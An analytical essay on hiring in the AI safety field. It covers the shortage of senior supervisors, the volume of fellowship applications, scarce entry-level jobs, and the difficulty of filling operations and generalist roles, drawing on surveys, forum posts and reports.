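The most serious concern about crowding is a shortage of supervision. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They said there were plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to direct them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little direction and can contribute almost immediately. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, they give more weight to a recommendation from a respected colleague who has worked with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or even publications. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar preference for people who can lead work on their own.

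AI is raising the standard juniors must meet to get hired. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it and somebody then has to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, and it hadn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up. It also found that some larger organisations could have supervised more people but had internal limits on headcount. Still, its account matches what Open Philanthropy reported after its 2018 hiring round.

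Although supervisors are scarce, newcomers take up supervisors' time only when somebody accepts them, presumably because that person thinks they are worth it. An employer spends no time supervising the applicants it rejects, and it rejects people partly to protect its supervisors' time.

Fellowships use far more supervision because they take many juniors at once. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of posts and documents on the field's hiring. Zurek expects 2,000–2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If each mentor took three fellows, they would need roughly 670 to 830 mentor placements that year. The true number of people is probably somewhat lower, because some do several fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, counts 13 links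 between the MATS and SPAR programmes alone.

Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. They apparently thought too few applicants were good enough. This is evidence against the idea that newcomers are overwhelming the mentors. MATS doesn't seem to lack volunteer mentors either. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. It may have thought many of the others would mentor badly, so this doesn't prove that good mentors are plentiful.

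The harder question is how fast the supply of supervisors can grow. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a 2023 post by a founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, points out that every senior person started as a junior. The founder thought many fairly junior people could already mentor, and that new organisations would give them somewhere to learn. But if each supervisor trains three people, and half of them can supervise others after three years, the supply grows only 2.5-fold in that time. The founder wanted the whole field to grow tenfold every two years. Growth anywhere near that rate would need people who learned to manage outside the field.

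### Reading applications

In a reply to *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, Muehlhauser wrote that a colleague had heard people wonder whether to apply at all, because they worried about wasting an organisation's time. He said Open Philanthropy didn't consider applications a waste. If it was short of staff, it could reject a larger share at each stage, but it couldn't learn anything about people who never applied. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group in Berkeley, strongly agreed. Muehlhauser added that whether applying is worth the applicant's time is "a different matter".

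A rough calculation supports him on both points. In 2026, one AI safety organisation reported 670 applications for one special projects job. Staff would need about 56 hours to read them at five minutes each, or a week and a half of one person's time. The candidates would spend about 23 times as long applying, if each took 1.9 hours (CEA's estimate). That is about 1,270 hours, or some seven months of full-time work.

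These inputs come from different employers, so the ratio is only illustrative. The five minutes cover only the first screen, and CEA's figure leaves out the time spent writing the application. Later stages take much more staff time. Aaron Gertler, who applied to Open Philanthropy in 2018, guessed that grading its research tests and interviewing the final candidates took about 500 hours. But an employer can limit that time by advancing fewer people, and a weak extra applicant rarely reaches those stages.

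Rejecting more people early has its own drawback. According to Zurek, a few fellowships receive thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers can spend very little time on each and may choose worse. Most of the staff involved distrust AI for reading CVs, although some use it to remove obvious mismatches. Careless applications could therefore hurt good candidates more than they hurt the employer. This is a reason to avoid sending them, but it gives serious candidates little reason not to apply.

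### Taking someone else's place

A newcomer who gets a job usually displaces the runner-up, and so adds only the difference in value between them, which leaders in the 2024 survey put at a median of $50,000 for a junior post. The runner-up may then take another job and displace someone else. The chain eventually ends when someone either fills a post that would have stayed empty or leaves the field. The newcomer adds much more in the first case.

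The second outcome looks more likely for inexperienced researchers. The Apollo founder guessed that the field had twice as many capable people as places, counting only those who could contribute within a month, and 20 times as many, counting those who might need up to half a year and decent mentoring. The founder, who had just started an organisation, admits to having no solid method and calls the post biased.

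AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June. Only 6%, about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so the share open to beginners could be higher. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found few entry-level jobs but many for people with one to four years' experience. The shortage of jobs may therefore be worst for people who have finished a degree but don't yet have a year or two of relevant experience.

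On the other hand, about 80% of the alumni in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* now work in AI safety. MATS reports the same share for its alumni from before 2025, and says that 10% founded an organisation in the field, which creates jobs instead of competing for them. Zurek doubts that 80% holds for every programme, especially short or remote ones. The field absorbed earlier fellows, but it may not be able to absorb over 2,000 a year.

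The Apollo founder argued that funding more organisations would take little away from the field, because many of the people they hired would otherwise do no safety work, and some might even join teams making AI more capable. The founder answered the objection that new organisations would keep talent from the leading labs that need it by saying that those labs have the money and status to hire people away.

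Another objection is that a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work, so the rest don't matter. The Apollo founder replied that nobody can reliably predict who those people will be. That is a reason to hire more people, but not to have more applicants for the same number of jobs. Hiring tests barely separate the top candidates, so one more top candidate does little harm and little good.

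### The people who fail

The time that failed applicants lose is the easiest effect to document. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application that ended without an offer: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Some of that work could be reused because other fellowships ask similar questions.

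Lost goodwill is harder to measure. The 2019 applicant warned that the hiring process could cause resentment, and said its message seemed to be "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people". Losing rejected applicants may hurt the field later if they would have become useful after a few years elsewhere.

Employers could reduce both losses with little effort. Zurek suggests that rejection emails list similar programmes and tell candidates when they met the bar but there was no room. Programmes could also let applicants whom another programme narrowly rejected skip the first stage. Open Philanthropy did something similar in 2018, when it reused tests that Gertler had already spent about eight hours on for GiveWell.

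### Jobs that newcomers can't fill

The AI safety field isn't simply full, since employers still struggle to fill some jobs. Operations jobs are among the hardest to fill, according to Zurek, especially senior ones such as head of operations. A good head of operations may let an organisation take on several more researchers. Employers usually want both experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who lack that commitment. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists chiefs of staff and people with policy experience among the hardest to find. Information security is also short of people, and Coefficient Giving's 2026 appeal showed that grantmaking is too.

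The number of jobs has also grown. 80,000 Hours advertised an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. Part of the increase may come from 80,000 Hours getting better at finding vacancies. The organisation thinks its job board understates demand for senior people, because employers often don't advertise those roles.

Still, more applicants of the usual kind might not help. Zurek had heard that many openings for generalists, who work in operations, management, communications or running programmes, draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. This evidence is anecdotal, but the core role that CEA failed to fill fits the pattern.

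Many experienced professionals from other fields struggle to get into AI safety. In 2026, a team investigating the field's hiring interviewed 18 professionals who were trying to enter it, along with seven organisation leaders and recruiters. The professionals had 15 years' experience on average, in areas such as law, government, technology and operations. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. For seven, carrying on no longer felt sustainable, and five had started building something of their own.

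Most of the 18 came through an earlier article by the same team about problems in the hiring pipeline, so people who made the move easily are probably missing. Employers also gave mixed accounts. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

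Part of the difficulty is a lack of what The Field Building Blog's *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* calls "context", roughly familiarity with the field and its ideas. Employers disagree about how much context a job needs. Several of Barnes's respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research if the applicant was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. But many of the professionals interviewed in 2026 had spent hundreds of hours on courses, conferences, fellowships and applications. Someone who is employable after a course may still not be competitive against hundreds of other applicants.

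Employers may also be searching too narrowly. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders (people who recruit, train and connect others in a field) outside AI safety, apart from EA community organisers. A commenter found this astounding, since the environmental, labour and voter registration movements have employed such people for decades. Zurek had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that such people exist but are hard to find, which sounds more like a recruiting problem than a shortage.

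### Researchers and generalists

According to a 2025 Forum post, the field created part of this shortage itself. The post listed more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who weren't researchers, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Since fellowships are the usual way into the field, people who are good at research get the credentials and later end up running organisations or doing advocacy, even if they are best at research. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might have been outstanding in government.

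The post compared two candidates for a senior management job. One had done MATS, become a researcher and risen to research manager. The other had an MBA, had managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. According to the post, many employers would probably see the first as more committed, even if the second had made real sacrifices.

A commenter with long hiring experience would also choose the researcher, but for a different reason. The commenter argued that a technical person can learn to manage adequately, while a manager can't easily learn enough of the technical side to set priorities well. A former civil servant who taught university maths agreed. They had once taught technical skills to non-technical staff at an EA organisation, and all of them dropped out.

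The argument is persuasive for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but much weaker for finance, recruitment or event management. Zurek notes that organisations can typically hire finance and legal staff from outside the field. The experienced commenter also conceded that, of four good hires who had looked less committed to EA than either imaginary candidate, two or three might not have got the job if the person reading their résumés hadn't recognised what made them stand out. MATS graduates rarely have that problem, because employers in the field know what MATS is.

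Topaz, agucova and Bates made a similar case in April 2026 in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, and attributed the gap to a lack of ways for ambitious juniors to gain the skills. The post announced the Generator Residency, which *AI Safety Needs Generalists* describes as a three-month programme in Berkeley for people early in their careers. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn. These programmes may help, but it will take years for a junior generalist to become the experienced head of operations that employers say they can't find.

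Some generalists doubt that the field needs them. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes spending six months on two voluntary projects for AI safety organisations while treating paid web design like a side project. Career advisers and people at a conference told Marais that the field needed generalist skills, but by June Marais had only promising leads and no paid contract. One commenter had spent more than six months looking for an operations role. Another, with over 20 years in communications, had heard the same encouragement but seen no sign of a shortage.

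DW11, who works in communications, replied that if demand for generalists were huge, they wouldn't have to work unpaid for months to get a job. DW11 thought people should at least say that the field needs "highly skilled generalists". Ben West, who was trying to hire some, asked how a job advertisement could convey that. He said that putting "senior" in the title might deter talented young people, and that asking for specific experience would exclude people who could do the job but hadn't done it before. Telling people to apply if they are highly skilled would mostly test their confidence. He could ask trusted contacts for referrals, but then he wouldn't hire anyone from outside his circle.
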